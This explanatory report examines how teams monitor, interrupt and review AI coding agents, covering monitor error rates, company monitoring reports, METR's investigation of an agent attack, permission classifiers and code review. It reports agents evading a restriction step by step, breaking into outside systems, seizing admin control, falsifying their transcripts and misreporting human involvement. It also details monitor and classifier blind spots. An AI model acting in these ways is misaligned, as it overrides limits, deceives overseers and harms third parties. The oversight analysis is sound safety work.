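The monitor in the top row correctly passes 98% of sound runs, but four out of five of its flags are false alarms. A buyer who saw only the 98% accuracy figure would not know this. Lowering the false alarm rate to 0.2% would save 30 hours a week without losing any faults, but that takes a better monitor. With its current monitor, the team can only raise the score at which a run gets flagged, which also removes some faulty runs from the queue.

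In practice the team starts from the hours it has. Twenty hours at ten minutes a run is enough for 120 flags. If the catch rate stayed at 90%, the highest false alarm rate that the team could afford would be

(120 − 45) / 9,950 = 0.75%

Since the catch rate will fall as the threshold rises, the real choice might look more like this:

| Flag runs that score at least | Faulty runs flagged | Sound runs flagged | Hours | Catch rate |
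|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 45 | 199 | 41 | 90% |
| 75 | 38 | 82 | 20 | 76% |
| 90 | 27 | 33 | 10 | 54% |

With twenty hours for reading, the threshold is 75. Going from ten hours to twenty adds 11 faulty runs to the queue, or one for about every 55 minutes of extra reading. Going from twenty to 41 adds another seven, or one for about every three hours. Three hours of reading is easier to justify for catching a deleted database than for catching a badly named variable.

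One reason to rank runs by expected harm instead of by the chance of a fault alone is that some faults take much longer to repair than others. Suppose one run has a 60% chance of containing a fault that would take an hour to repair, and another has a 5% chance of containing one that would take 200 hours. The expected repair time is 0.6 hours for the first run and 10 hours for the second, so the reviewer should open the second first, even though it probably has no fault. A monitor that sorts runs by its confidence that they contain a fault would put the first run ahead.

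The illustration optimistically assumes that ten minutes is enough to review a run that lasted several hours, and that reviewers reject every faulty run they open. In the last of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' three studies of a web agent, people rejected only 13 of 24 wrong answers. If reviewers of code rejected faulty runs at the same rate, they would catch about 21 of the 38 in the queue.

The team would also have trouble finding out what it misses. At a threshold of 75, 12 faulty runs are among the 9,880 that nobody reads. A reviewer who opened 100 of these at random would have an 11% chance of finding at least one faulty run. Estimating the catch rate by planting runs with known faults takes less effort, but it works only to the extent that the planted faults resemble the real ones.

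### Grouping similar runs

Grouping lets a team deal with more flags in the same time. Suppose 60 of the 82 false alarms come from one nightly job that legitimately reads a password file. If the software groups flagged runs by the rule they matched and the files they touched, the reviewer sees a single entry with a count of 60. She can read three of the runs and dismiss the rest, which takes half an hour instead of ten hours. She can then lower the threshold and spend the time saved on the additional flags.

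Grouping also makes recurring faults easier to see. If 20 agents all misread the same outdated instruction, their failures look like one large problem when grouped, rather than 20 small ones in a list.

It is poor at revealing the rare bad run that resembles many good ones. If in one of those 60 runs the agent also sent the passwords to an unfamiliar server, a reviewer who opens three at random has a 5% chance of picking it. Grouping runs by Bühler and colleagues' similarity measure would not help, for the reason given earlier. A sensible precaution is to list separately any run that did something no other run in its group did, such as contacting a new host.

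### What OpenAI and Anthropic report about their own monitoring

Companies that build coding agents also use them heavily, and have published some details of how they monitor them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a move from checking single actions to reading whole runs. A limited group of staff had been using a model built to work alone for very long periods, and it behaved in ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had not captured. In one case it got around a restriction through a series of steps, each of which could look acceptable on its own.

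OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that checks the run, as it progresses, for signs that the model is bypassing an instruction or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who examines it and lets the model continue if the alarm was false. The first person to review a flag is therefore the one who started the run, who knows best what they asked for but also wants the job finished.

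To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed "a small set" of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the actions the safeguards missed to be of low severity. One was a command that would have killed every process the model was allowed to kill on its machine, but it timed out before it took effect. The low rating makes sense if nothing important was running there, or if OpenAI rated the result rather than the attempt.

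The replay is weak evidence about the monitor's accuracy. OpenAI points out that the model does not always repeat its misbehaviour in a replay, so the old and new results are not strictly comparable. The test also can't show how often the monitor interrupts sound work, because OpenAI chose situations where the model was known to have misbehaved. OpenAI says the monitor's first version was deliberately conservative and that it has since reduced needless interruptions. It does not say how many sessions the monitor covers, how many it flags or how many flags are false alarms.

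In July 2026, agents taking a cybersecurity test inside OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, OpenAI had focused its monitoring of models' reasoning on employees' use of coding agents and less on research workloads such as this test. It now aims to monitor every workload in which a model has access to tools.

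It also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity is discovered, and it pages them at any hour for the most severe alerts. Staff who can't establish within 30 minutes that a flag is a false alarm are expected to pause the activity. An unclear flag therefore stops somebody's experiment as well as taking up a reviewer's time. The rule is practical only if severe flags are rare or quick to resolve.

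OpenAI says its current monitoring would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is a retrospective estimate for a system the company revised in response to the incident. The people paged would also have had to act, and an earlier alert gives some reason to doubt that they would have. On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious network scanning. Responders traced it to agents in an earlier round of the same test and found that the agents were using an internal software store as an improvised message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

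A week later, the agents' activity made the store unavailable, and a second investigation found that the agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The break-in at Hugging Face began four days later, yet a table of catch rates would count the alert of 27 June as a success.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists several layers of oversight for the company's own use of Claude, including informal monitoring by staff during ordinary work, automatic offline monitoring of Claude Code use, monitoring of pull requests, and security monitoring. "Offline" normally means that the monitor reads a run after it has finished, so it can't stop the run.

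The blog rud.is (2026) points out that the company's August 2026 risk report has no separate chapter on offensive hacking, but considers hacking the main reason for the report's changes, including those in the appendix on monitoring. It traces this to an outside test in which the UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Mythos 5 had acted against real people and organisations.

Judging how well the layers work would require at least two figures that a list of them does not provide: the share of flagged runs that are faulty and the number of faulty runs that never reach a reviewer.

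Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) refers to three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests that a misconfiguration left connected to the internet. In a letter to the company, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, notes that by Anthropic's own account the earliest incident occurred in April and went undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic began to review its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own failure. The letter also says that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggests its systems would ever have caught the incidents unaided. This is a critic's reading of what the reply left out, but the timing of the review supports it.

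Searching old records is possible but takes a lot of work. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models that reached the open internet* describes a two-stage search, the first of which flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9% of the total) for closer review. Reading those at ten minutes each would have taken people 1.5 million hours, so Anthropic used its own models, along with tools that examine a model's internal workings. Even so, it did not find an incident from January until August.

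Using two stages shortens the queue, but each stage also removes some faulty runs. If each catches 90% of the faulty runs that reach it, the two together catch 81%. Reviewers who see only the final queue can't tell which stage removed the other faulty runs.

### Reading the record after the Hugging Face attack

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an unusually frank account of such a search. METR evaluates AI models independently of the companies that make them. Two of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI's offices to find out what the agents had done before and during the attack.

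The data included 1.2 million entries from an improvised message board that about 1,200 agents had used to communicate, and about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' reasoning. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and a person reading at an ordinary speed needs around 50 hours to read one million tokens.

The team began with fixed rules based on patterns in the entries' names. Using these rules, they identified 1.05 million entries as fragments of only 5,855 files. After software reassembled the files, a little over 70,000 distinct messages and files remained. About 82,000 entries, or 7%, matched no pattern, and the team left them unsorted because looser rules would have matched more entries wrongly.

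Next, GPT-5.6 Sol searched all the transcripts twelve times, each time for one kind of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face or trying to deceive people. For each relevant entry, it wrote an explanation and rated the entry's importance from 1 to 5. Other agents running on the same model then read the highest-rated entries and some random ones, and wrote reports. The investigators mostly read the excerpts these agents picked out, along with some random passages.

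Individual messages were often unintelligible because the agents wrote in a dense private shorthand. The team had one model summarise important messages using what their writers and readers were doing at the time as context, and a second model sort them into 56 kinds of work. This grouping revealed large joint projects that nobody could have seen in a list of messages, but it was unreliable in places. The second model could not consistently distinguish attempts to trick the test's scoring program from attempts to tamper with logs, so the team merged the two categories.

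Perhaps most usefully, the investigators checked what the initial selection had missed. OpenAI had first given them about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, but the initial search had found transcripts from the agents behind only three of these. OpenAI repeated the exercise on a larger sample and estimated that the search had covered roughly 30% of the activity.

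OpenAI then supplied a much larger set, selected by a simple search for the name of the message board. This time the investigators found the exact action behind 93 of 100 random messages and the likely author of six more. A team can test its own monitor in the same way if it has a second record, such as a list of changes that it later had to undo. The team would trace each change back to the run that caused it and count how many of those runs the monitor had flagged.

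The automated readers made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One left out a large amount of data when it prepared a chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. When an agent attached a harmless-sounding description to a malicious change, the deception was not clear from the summary. METR believes that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without the automated readers.

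Problems that nobody had defined a category for were especially easy to miss. Some agents had falsified commands or results in their own transcripts, and an early search for deception did not detect this. After the investigators came across examples, they added a search for tampering. It led them to 96 transcripts with clear evidence of tampering, about 7% of the total, but still missed some known cases. The falsifications they found were small and obvious tests, and they can't rule out subtler ones. This matters beyond this case because almost every monitor relies on the recorded tool calls being accurate.

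Even after all this filtering, the investigators say they did not have time to read and use much of the final analysis for three of the twelve searches, including the one for attempts to evade security checks. The models had produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free.

The investigators do not know why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. They could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had misled them, and about 5% of the agents under investigation ran on the same model. The scope they had agreed with OpenAI did not cover whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern or how effective the company's safeguards were. They could not question the research model behind most of the attack, or run it again under different conditions, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

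## Watching and interrupting an agent while it works

The METR investigators read about an attack after it had ended. A developer who watches an agent during a run can still stop it before it deletes a database or spends an hour on the wrong task. But agents work faster than people read, so she has to decide how often the agent should stop and wait for her.

### Five ways to supervise a run

Coding tools offer roughly five arrangements, and many people mix them.

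| Arrangement | What the developer sees when she decides | What she lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | The next command or edit | The reasons for it, and any sign of steps the agent skipped |
| Approve only risky actions | A request to go beyond set limits | Whatever the agent did within the limits |
| Let a classifier approve | Usually nothing | The actions that the classifier allowed |
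| Receive notifications | A message that the agent has finished, is stuck or has hit a limit | The context, which she must reconstruct after doing something else |
| Look only at the end | The self-report, the diff and the test results | Any chance to prevent an action that she can't undo |

Claude Code's default is close to the first arrangement. It reads files freely but asks before changing a file or running most commands, according to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*. A few commands that software can recognise as safe run without a prompt, such as `echo`, which only prints text.

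With these settings, the developer in the export example would get three prompts, for the altered comparison, the new test and the command that runs the tests. Each request is reasonable. The second contains the clue, an order with a date but no time, but she would have to look closely to notice it. She could not learn from any prompt that the agent never ran the export on real orders, because prompts appear only for actions the agent tries to take.

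Approving only risky actions requires a definition of risk. A *sandbox* supplies a simple one by using the operating system to limit what the agent can reach. Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent write inside the project folder and blocks network access unless the user allows it. Attempts to reach anything outside trigger a notification, according to Anthropic's documentation. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%. The export fix would probably produce no prompts in a sandbox, since the edits and tests stay inside the project. That is fine if the prompts are meant to protect other systems, but the developer also loses three chances to notice the faulty code.

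Notifications let a developer do other work while an agent runs. If the agent waits for her answer, it may sit idle for hours, and if it carries on, she may be too late to prevent what the notification describes. According to Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, software developers today most typically hand over a bounded task and stay nearby, able to interrupt but mostly not involved.

A developer can safely wait until the end to review an agent's work if she can undo everything it did. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents, about half of them in software engineering. It judged 0.8% of the actions to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a run of 300 tool calls would contain two or three irreversible actions. If a tool could reliably identify those before they happened,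 the developer could leave the rest until the end.

### What a 93% approval rate means

Users approve about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's usage data. The company presents this as a sign of *approval fatigue*, in which people pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them. But users who read every prompt carefully would also approve nearly all of them if nearly every request were harmless.

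Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful. One developer reads every request. Another refuses just as many, but her refusals are unrelated to whether the requests are harmful.

| | Reads every request | Refuses without regard to harm |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 10 of 10 | About 1 of 10 |
| Harmless requests refused | 60 of 990 | About 69 of 990 |
| Approval rate | 93% | 93% |

The careful developer might refuse 60 harmless requests because she prefers another approach. Both developers have the same approval rate, although one catches every harmful request and the other misses nine.

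Only a small share of the actions in Anthropic's data are irreversible, which gives the innocent reading some support. But the total includes file reads and other steps that never trigger a prompt, so harmful requests are probably more common among prompts than among tool calls in general.

The most direct way to separate the two readings would be to have experts label a random sample of requests, including approved ones, as harmful or harmless without knowing what the user decided. Comparing how often users refused each kind would then show whether they can tell the two apart. Harmful requests are rare, so a company might need to add simulated ones that do nothing if approved.

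Decision times would also help show whether people read what they approve. People who do should take longer over a ten-line script than over a familiar test command. Anyone who approves both within a second hasn't read the script. A fast approval alone proves little, because an experienced developer recognises a familiar command at a glance.

A company could check whether people approve comparable requests more readily late in a session than at the start. Anthropic says that attention falls as approvals accumulate, but an average approval rate over all prompts can't show this. The records should be long enough to test it, since Anthropic reports that Claude Code users now average 20 hours a week with the tool.

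### Letting a classifier approve

Claude Code's auto mode hands most of these decisions to a *classifier*, a model that sorts proposed actions into allowed and blocked. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, file reads, searches and edits inside the project go ahead unchecked. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which makes a quick decision and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it blocks an action, the same model reviews it again, this time reasoning through the case before making the final decision.

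After a final block, the agent receives the reason and tries to find a safer way to continue. The developer isn't told until the agent has been blocked three times in a row or 20 times in one session. The program then stops the agent and asks her. If there is no user interface, the program ends the run instead.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose so that its justifications can't sway the classifier, and removes tool results because they may contain an attacker's instructions. But if a user asks the agent to cancel a job without naming it, and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the classifier's input doesn't show whether the agent found that name in a list or made it up. Anthropic accepted this limitation partly because the classifier did worse on its test cases when this text was included.

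Anthropic measured the error rates itself. The safe actions came from its employees' use of Claude Code, and the dangerous ones were 52 real cases and 1,000 invented attempts to send private data elsewhere.

| | Sound actions blocked | Real dangerous actions allowed | Invented data thefts allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both steps | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second look removes nearly all the false alarms but lets through more than twice as many dangerous actions. The 17% is about 9 of the 52 cases, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 9% to 30%.

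The miss rate could be higher on new cases than on these 52. The 52 come from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they leave out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used them to tune the quick check and to choose what the classifier reads.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a pull request has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the shared code history. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions to fix this but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

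Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise turn off all prompts, and arguably a step back for those who carefully approve each action. Most users probably fall between these groups. Whether the classifier does better than these users depends on what share of the same 52 actions they would have let through, which the 93% approval rate does not measure.

Gomes and McPeak's *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* describes a similar feature in the code editor Cursor. Cursor's classifier can open files before it decides, which matters for a command such as `python script.py`, whose safety depends on the script. With the malicious citation-checking skill, it could have opened the script and found that it uploaded private keys. Anthropic's classifier would have seen the command but not the contents of a script that the agent had not written itself.

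Cursor's classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats in this mode are interrupted at least once. Gomes and McPeak contrast this with some business customers whose settings used to block roughly 40% of actions. Comparing 7% with 40% doesn't show how far interruptions fell, because the first is a share of chats and the second is a share of actions, and a chat can contain hundreds of actions.

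The company tested the classifier on 6,122 labelled actions from its own developers' sessions and on invented dangerous cases. It also ran cases repeatedly to find those whose verdict changed between runs. Gomes and McPeak give no error rates, so their 4% is ambiguous in the same way as Anthropic's 93%. A classifier that blocks little may be accurate or merely lenient.

### A hundred quick decisions or five slow ones

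Suppose a developer's agents make 100 requests a day. Answering all of them at 8 seconds each would take her about 13 minutes. If software instead chose five for her to examine for two minutes each, she would spend 10 minutes.

Eight seconds is long enough for a reviewer to read a short command and notice that it deletes a folder outside the project. In two minutes she could also open a script, check which database it uses and look back at what the agent was trying to do. But the other 95 requests would go through without her seeing them.

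Over 20 working days, the agents make 2,000 requests. Assume that 20 are dangerous, that she could recognise 12 of them in eight seconds each, and that she would need two minutes for each of the other eight.

| Policy | Dangerous requests caught |
|---|---|
| 100 a day, reading every one | 12 of 20 |
| 100 a day, reading half | About 6 of 20 |
| 5 a day, if the software selects 80% of the dangerous ones | 16 of 20 |
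| 5 a day, if the software selects 40% of them | 8 of 20 |

The slow policy beats careful reading only if the software selects more than 12 of the 20 dangerous requests. If the developer has started to click through half her prompts, it needs to select only seven. Even perfect software would fill most of her queue with harmless requests, because dangerous ones are rare.

If returning to her own work takes another 30 seconds after each interruption, the quick policy takes 63 minutes a day and the slow one takes 12.5 minutes. A fixed rule could often block the requests that she can recognise as dangerous in eight seconds, so her time is better spent on the rest.

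Neither policy helps much with the export bug. The quick one gives her eight seconds to look at a one-character change. The slow one would probably never show it to her, because software that looks for dangerous actions would not select an ordinary edit.

### How developers oversee agents in practice

Besides responding to prompts, a developer can supervise a run by following the log and stepping in when something looks wrong. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that experienced users seldom do this. They interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. All used agents at least weekly for professional work, and 12 used them daily.

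The study describes four forms of oversight. *A priori control* means writing standing instructions or restricting what the agent may do before the task begins. One developer kept a list of things the agent must never delete, while another used the default settings. In *co-planning*, the developer and the agent work out a plan together. Developers often split the job into small pieces that they could test separately, and sometimes wrote the central piece of code themselves. *Real-time monitoring* means following the agent's actions or reasoning as it works and intervening if necessary. *Post hoc review*, which the developers talked about most, means checking and correcting the result.

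The developers rarely monitored agents in real time. Most never made a point of reading the agent's reasoning, and those who looked at it or at the log only skimmed. They relied on rough cues, such as an unusually long run or a conversation with unusually many turns. One developer had noticed that after 30 minutes to an hour, the agent began doing things nobody had asked for. Watching for these cues took almost no effort, but they would not have helped with the export fix, which was short and went smoothly.

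Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that developers saw little need to watch because they gave agents small tasks. Anthropic's usage data fit this explanation, since the median stretch of uninterrupted work in Claude Code lasted only about 45 seconds. But the longest 0.1% of stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The interviews took place before this increase, so they offer little evidence about how people oversee such long runs.

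When reviewing the result, the developers relied on shortcuts. Some judged the work by the agent's plan, assuming the agent had followed it. That assumption is risky, because in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's data, an average of 36% of planned steps did not appear in the logs in the planned order. Many took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, which would have misled them about the export fix. They also skimmed summaries, explanations and lists of changes for anything odd.

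The fourth shortcut was to trust the agent in areas the developer did not know well. One developer released a feature in Go, a language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that it looked legitimate. Another gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when the agents agreed, although both can make the same mistake.

Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. That seems fair for people with more output than they can read, but interviews can't measure how many faults the shortcuts let through. The sample is also narrow, since 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The interviewers asked what people did before, during and after a run, so the four forms partly reflect the questions.

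Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) report more reassuring results in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*. They watched 13 experienced developers work with agents for 45 minutes each and surveyed 99 others. All 13 kept some control over how the agent built the software. Nine, who were working within their expertise, carefully reviewed every change. Three who were working outside their expertise did not necessarily read the code, but they closely monitored the agent's decisions and the program's behavior. Two of them rejected extra software packages that the agent tried to install.

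Only four of the 13 developers watched the agent's thinking, so the two studies conflict less than the title suggests. The developers Huang and colleagues observed kept control mainly by giving agents little to do at a time. They requested a median of 1.8 steps per prompt, and the two with plans of more than 70 steps never let the agent carry out more than six at once. Their attention may have been unusual because they were explaining their work aloud to researchers. The survey went to people active in AI-related code repositories, and 6% responded. Neither the observations nor the survey measured how many faults this control caught.

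A much smaller study, *I'm Not Reading All of That* (Catalan, Monderin and colleagues, 2026), observed attention falling within a single task. Four engineers at a software company in the Philippines asked the agent Cline to write a script that copied data between Excel files. All four were attentive while planning, but two looked away from the screen while the agent worked. A third engineer's remark about the output gave the study its title. At the end, the engineers mostly checked whether the Excel file was right.

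None of the four could then say how many functions the script contained, and only two could explain what the first function did. A competent reviewer could ignore the number of functions, but failing to explain the code is more worrying. The study did not compare the four with engineers who wrote the script themselves, and it used a single task whose result was easy to check. Checking the file first may have been a sensible use of time. One engineer found inconsistencies that way and gave the agent clearer instructions until the result was right.

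### Do experienced users interrupt more?

New users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions behind them do so in over 40%, according to Anthropic. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is one stretch of work by the agent. Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving each step but actively monitor the agent and intervene when needed. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concludes from the same figures that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Although the rate nearly doubles, experienced users still don't interrupt about 91% of turns.

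Anthropic's interpretation is plausible, but there are other explanations. Someone who approves each action can refuse at the prompt and has less need to interrupt. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input. The approval figures cover only people who joined after 19 September 2025. Reaching 750 sessions by mid-February took about five a day, so the most experienced group is made up of unusually heavy users, who may have behaved differently from the start. Both averages can also rise even if the people who stopped approving each action are not the ones who interrupt.

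An interruption isn't always a sign of oversight either. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, people interrupted to correct the agent or supply missing technical context in 32% of cases. In 17% the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. Claude assigned these reasons, and privacy rules prevented Anthropic's staff from checking them against the conversations. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an experimental study of oversight, cautions that a lot of back-and-forth can consist of automatic requests for corrections, while little engagement may mean that the user specified the task well.

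Other Anthropic figures suggest less supervision. Interventions by its own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. For customers' agents, a person was involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones. Both percentages are upper limits, because Claude sometimes reported that a person was involved when no one was.

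Agents can also stop on their own. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. A question is easier to deal with than a long log because the developer can see what to decide. In 35% of these stops, the agent offered a choice between approaches. But an agent asks only about doubts it has recognised. In the export example, it didn't ask about the timestamp format because it treated the format as settled.

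### Why redirecting often fails

A developer who spots a mistake halfway through a run can correct the agent and let it continue. Two of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed found this inefficient and unreliable. One said they had to stop the agent, rewrite the prompt and start again because it did not get back on track even with the right context.

A likely reason is that the mistaken plan and the steps based on it stay in the conversation that the agent program resends to the model. The correction is only a small addition at the end. A new run with a better prompt starts without the mistaken plan or those steps. The developer who noticed agents drifting after half an hour also blamed the amount of accumulated context. The study did not test this explanation.

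Tang and colleagues' logs seem to show the opposite. Few episodes were visibly resolved, and in most of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected. But if a developer gave up and started over in a new session, the old log would show no resolution, so that count would miss failed redirections.

Correcting an agent also gives the developer more to review. Two of the developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they had to review the code again after each fix, partly because the agent might have changed other places. Starting again from a saved copy of the files avoids mixing old mistakes with new repairs, and less work has to be redone if the developer notices the problem early. Restoring the copy can't undo anything the agent did outside those files, such as sending an email or changing a live database.

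## Reviewing the finished change

If nobody stops a run, the pull request is the last good chance to catch a fault before the code goes into use. Often only one person reviews it. Maliha Noushin Raida and Daqing Hou of the Rochester Institute of Technology examined 25,264 pull requests that agents opened on GitHub between May and July 2025. In 78.9% of them, a single developer handled the review, any fixes and the merge decision, according to Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026). Projects merged 81.2% of the pull requests that one person reviewed and 80.3% of those that several people worked on. However, merge rates are a weak measure of quality, and the two groups of pull requests contained different work, with new features most common among lone reviewers and bug fixes most common among groups.

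Review by a second person is more common in the AI-related organisations covered in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of their pull requests that showed no trace of AI use. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower, but weighting the results by contributor removed the gap.

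A thorough review has six steps, and a different signal helps with each.

| Step | Most useful signal | What the signal leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Read the intent | The developer's original request | Whether the request was complete |
| Sort the files by risk | Risk labels and a diff grouped by purpose | Risky edits in files that look harmless |
| Inspect evidence of testing | Test results and the commands behind them | Cases that no test covers |
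| Read the critical parts | The diff | Unchanged code that the edit affects |
| Look up anything unclear | A link to the agent's session | Edits made outside the session |
| Decide | The list of questions still open | How the change behaves in real use |

### What the change is for

Many tools write the pull request's description by having a model summarise the diff. The summary can list what the code now does, but a model given only the diff has to infer why the developer wanted the change. For the export fix, the summary might read "Includes orders from the last day of the month", which repeats the agent's mistake. The developer's request was that March's export is missing every order from the 31st, and a reviewer who has that request can check the code against it.

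For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), Newman, Bird and colleagues interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 others at the large software company where the researchers worked, apparently Microsoft. Compared with the time before AI-assisted coding, 47% of respondents said that change descriptions lacked needed context less often, and 20% said more often. AI-generated descriptions may well explain the improvement. But 49% said that authors were more often unable to explain or justify a change, and 26% said less often. Reviewers can no longer rely on a clear description as a sign that the author understood the code.

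Respondents also picked the two remedies that had helped them most. Of these respondents, 26% chose giving reviewers more context on the author's intent, and 27% chose expecting authors to review their own work before submitting it. These are opinions rather than measured effects, and only about 9% of the people invited took part.

Knowing that an agent wrote the code seems to help less. Only 10% ranked information about how the pull request was made and how well the author understood it among their top two. One interviewee would check every condition in a person's code for logic errors, but another found AI disclosures not useful in practice. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked reviewers' eyes as they read code containing planted faults, with some passages labelled as the output of a fictional AI tool. Reviewers spent more time on the labelled code but scrutinised it no more closely.

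### Which files to read first

Review tools commonly list changed files alphabetically. A reviewer who starts at the top and tires along the way will read the `admin` folder more closely than the `payments` folder, although a mistake in payments would do more harm. Sorting files by risk avoids this if the risk labels are right.

Reviewers often lack such guidance. LeadDev, a publisher for software engineering leaders, surveyed 377 engineers and leaders in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom completed the survey. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored it. Kerner (2026) reports in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders* that 68% said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need deeper scrutiny. Only 18% said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how far a change's effects could spread.

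A tool can assign risk labels using fixed rules or a model's judgement, and people disagree about which rules to use. Harjot Gill, CodeRabbit's chief executive, told Kerner that he would base the label on the type of failure and how far the damage could spread, whoever wrote the code. He would send changes to payments, access rights, database structure or interfaces that other teams use to an engineer who owns that area. Danjou (2026), in *The Code Review Bottleneck Is You*, sorts by the kind of edit. He would automatically merge routine library updates that pass their tests and security scan, spot-check code that has been reorganised without changing what it does, and save deep review for edits that change behaviour, touch shared interfaces or are hard to reverse. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, also considers how long the code will live and how many people need to understand it.

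The export fix changes one character in a report, so Gill's list of sensitive areas would not single it out, but Danjou's rule would because the edit changes behaviour. Danjou's company sells merge automation, and neither he nor Gill reports how many faults get through when changes receive little or no review.

Some tools also regroup the diff by purpose. If an agent renames a function in forty places and changes one calculation, the reviewer sees the forty renames together and the calculation separately. However, the model doing the grouping may put a change in behaviour among the renames, where the reviewer could miss it. Software can check for this without a model by applying the same rename to the old code and comparing the result with the agent's version. Any remaining difference is not a rename and needs reading.

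Newman and colleagues asked developers about their use of AI for review. Most (79%) used it to understand a pull request or guide their review, but only 25% used it to decide which changes in a pull request to look at first.

### Testing, reading and deciding

Osmani (2026) argues in *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works* that a pull request without evidence that it works only passes the checking on to someone else. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 40% of respondents said that pull requests lacked evidence of adequate testing at least half the time. AI may not be to blame, since 34% found this more common than before and 34% found it less common.

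Passing tests are weak evidence if the agent wrote them. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten agents chains of 20 requests from the histories of real Python projects and checked each result with tests the agents couldn't see. The agents' own tests barely lowered their chance of submitting faulty work.

A reviewer can run the new tests on the old code. A test that passes there can't show that the change fixed anything. Cuadron and Gupta selected their hidden tests this way, keeping only those that failed on the old code and passed on the developers' version. But the test in the export example meets this standard too, because the old code also dropped an order stored as midnight on the 31st. The reviewer still has to look at the test data and ask whether a real order would have a time.

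Tests for the reported problem can also pass while the change breaks something else. One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees described a fix that worked but damaged the way people nearly always view their mail. The team noticed the damage only after merging the fix.

The reviewer then reads the parts of the diff that could do the most damage. A diff includes little of the surrounding code, so the reviewer can't tell from it whether the project already has a function that does the same thing. In the survey, 27% of respondents said that at least half the time, they found code that duplicated existing functions. A quick search of the project for similar names finds some of these duplicates.

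Sometimes a line makes no sense and the author can't explain it. If the tool has linked the commit to the agent's session, the reviewer can find the step that introduced the line and read what came just before it. She can also search the session for a particular action. In the export session, a search for the command that runs the export would return nothing, so she would learn within seconds that the agent never ran it, which she might have missed when reading several hundred entries. The session won't explain edits that a person made afterwards, and the link is useful only while the team keeps the trace.

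Finally, she approves the change, asks for corrections or rejects it. If she asks an agent for corrections, she should name the case that fails, writing "An order from 14:05 on 31 March is missing" rather than "Still broken". When Cuadron and Gupta told GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 only that verification had failed, the models fixed about 30% of their mistakes after one message and 54 to 59% after eight. One message naming the failing tests worked about as well as three that didn't.

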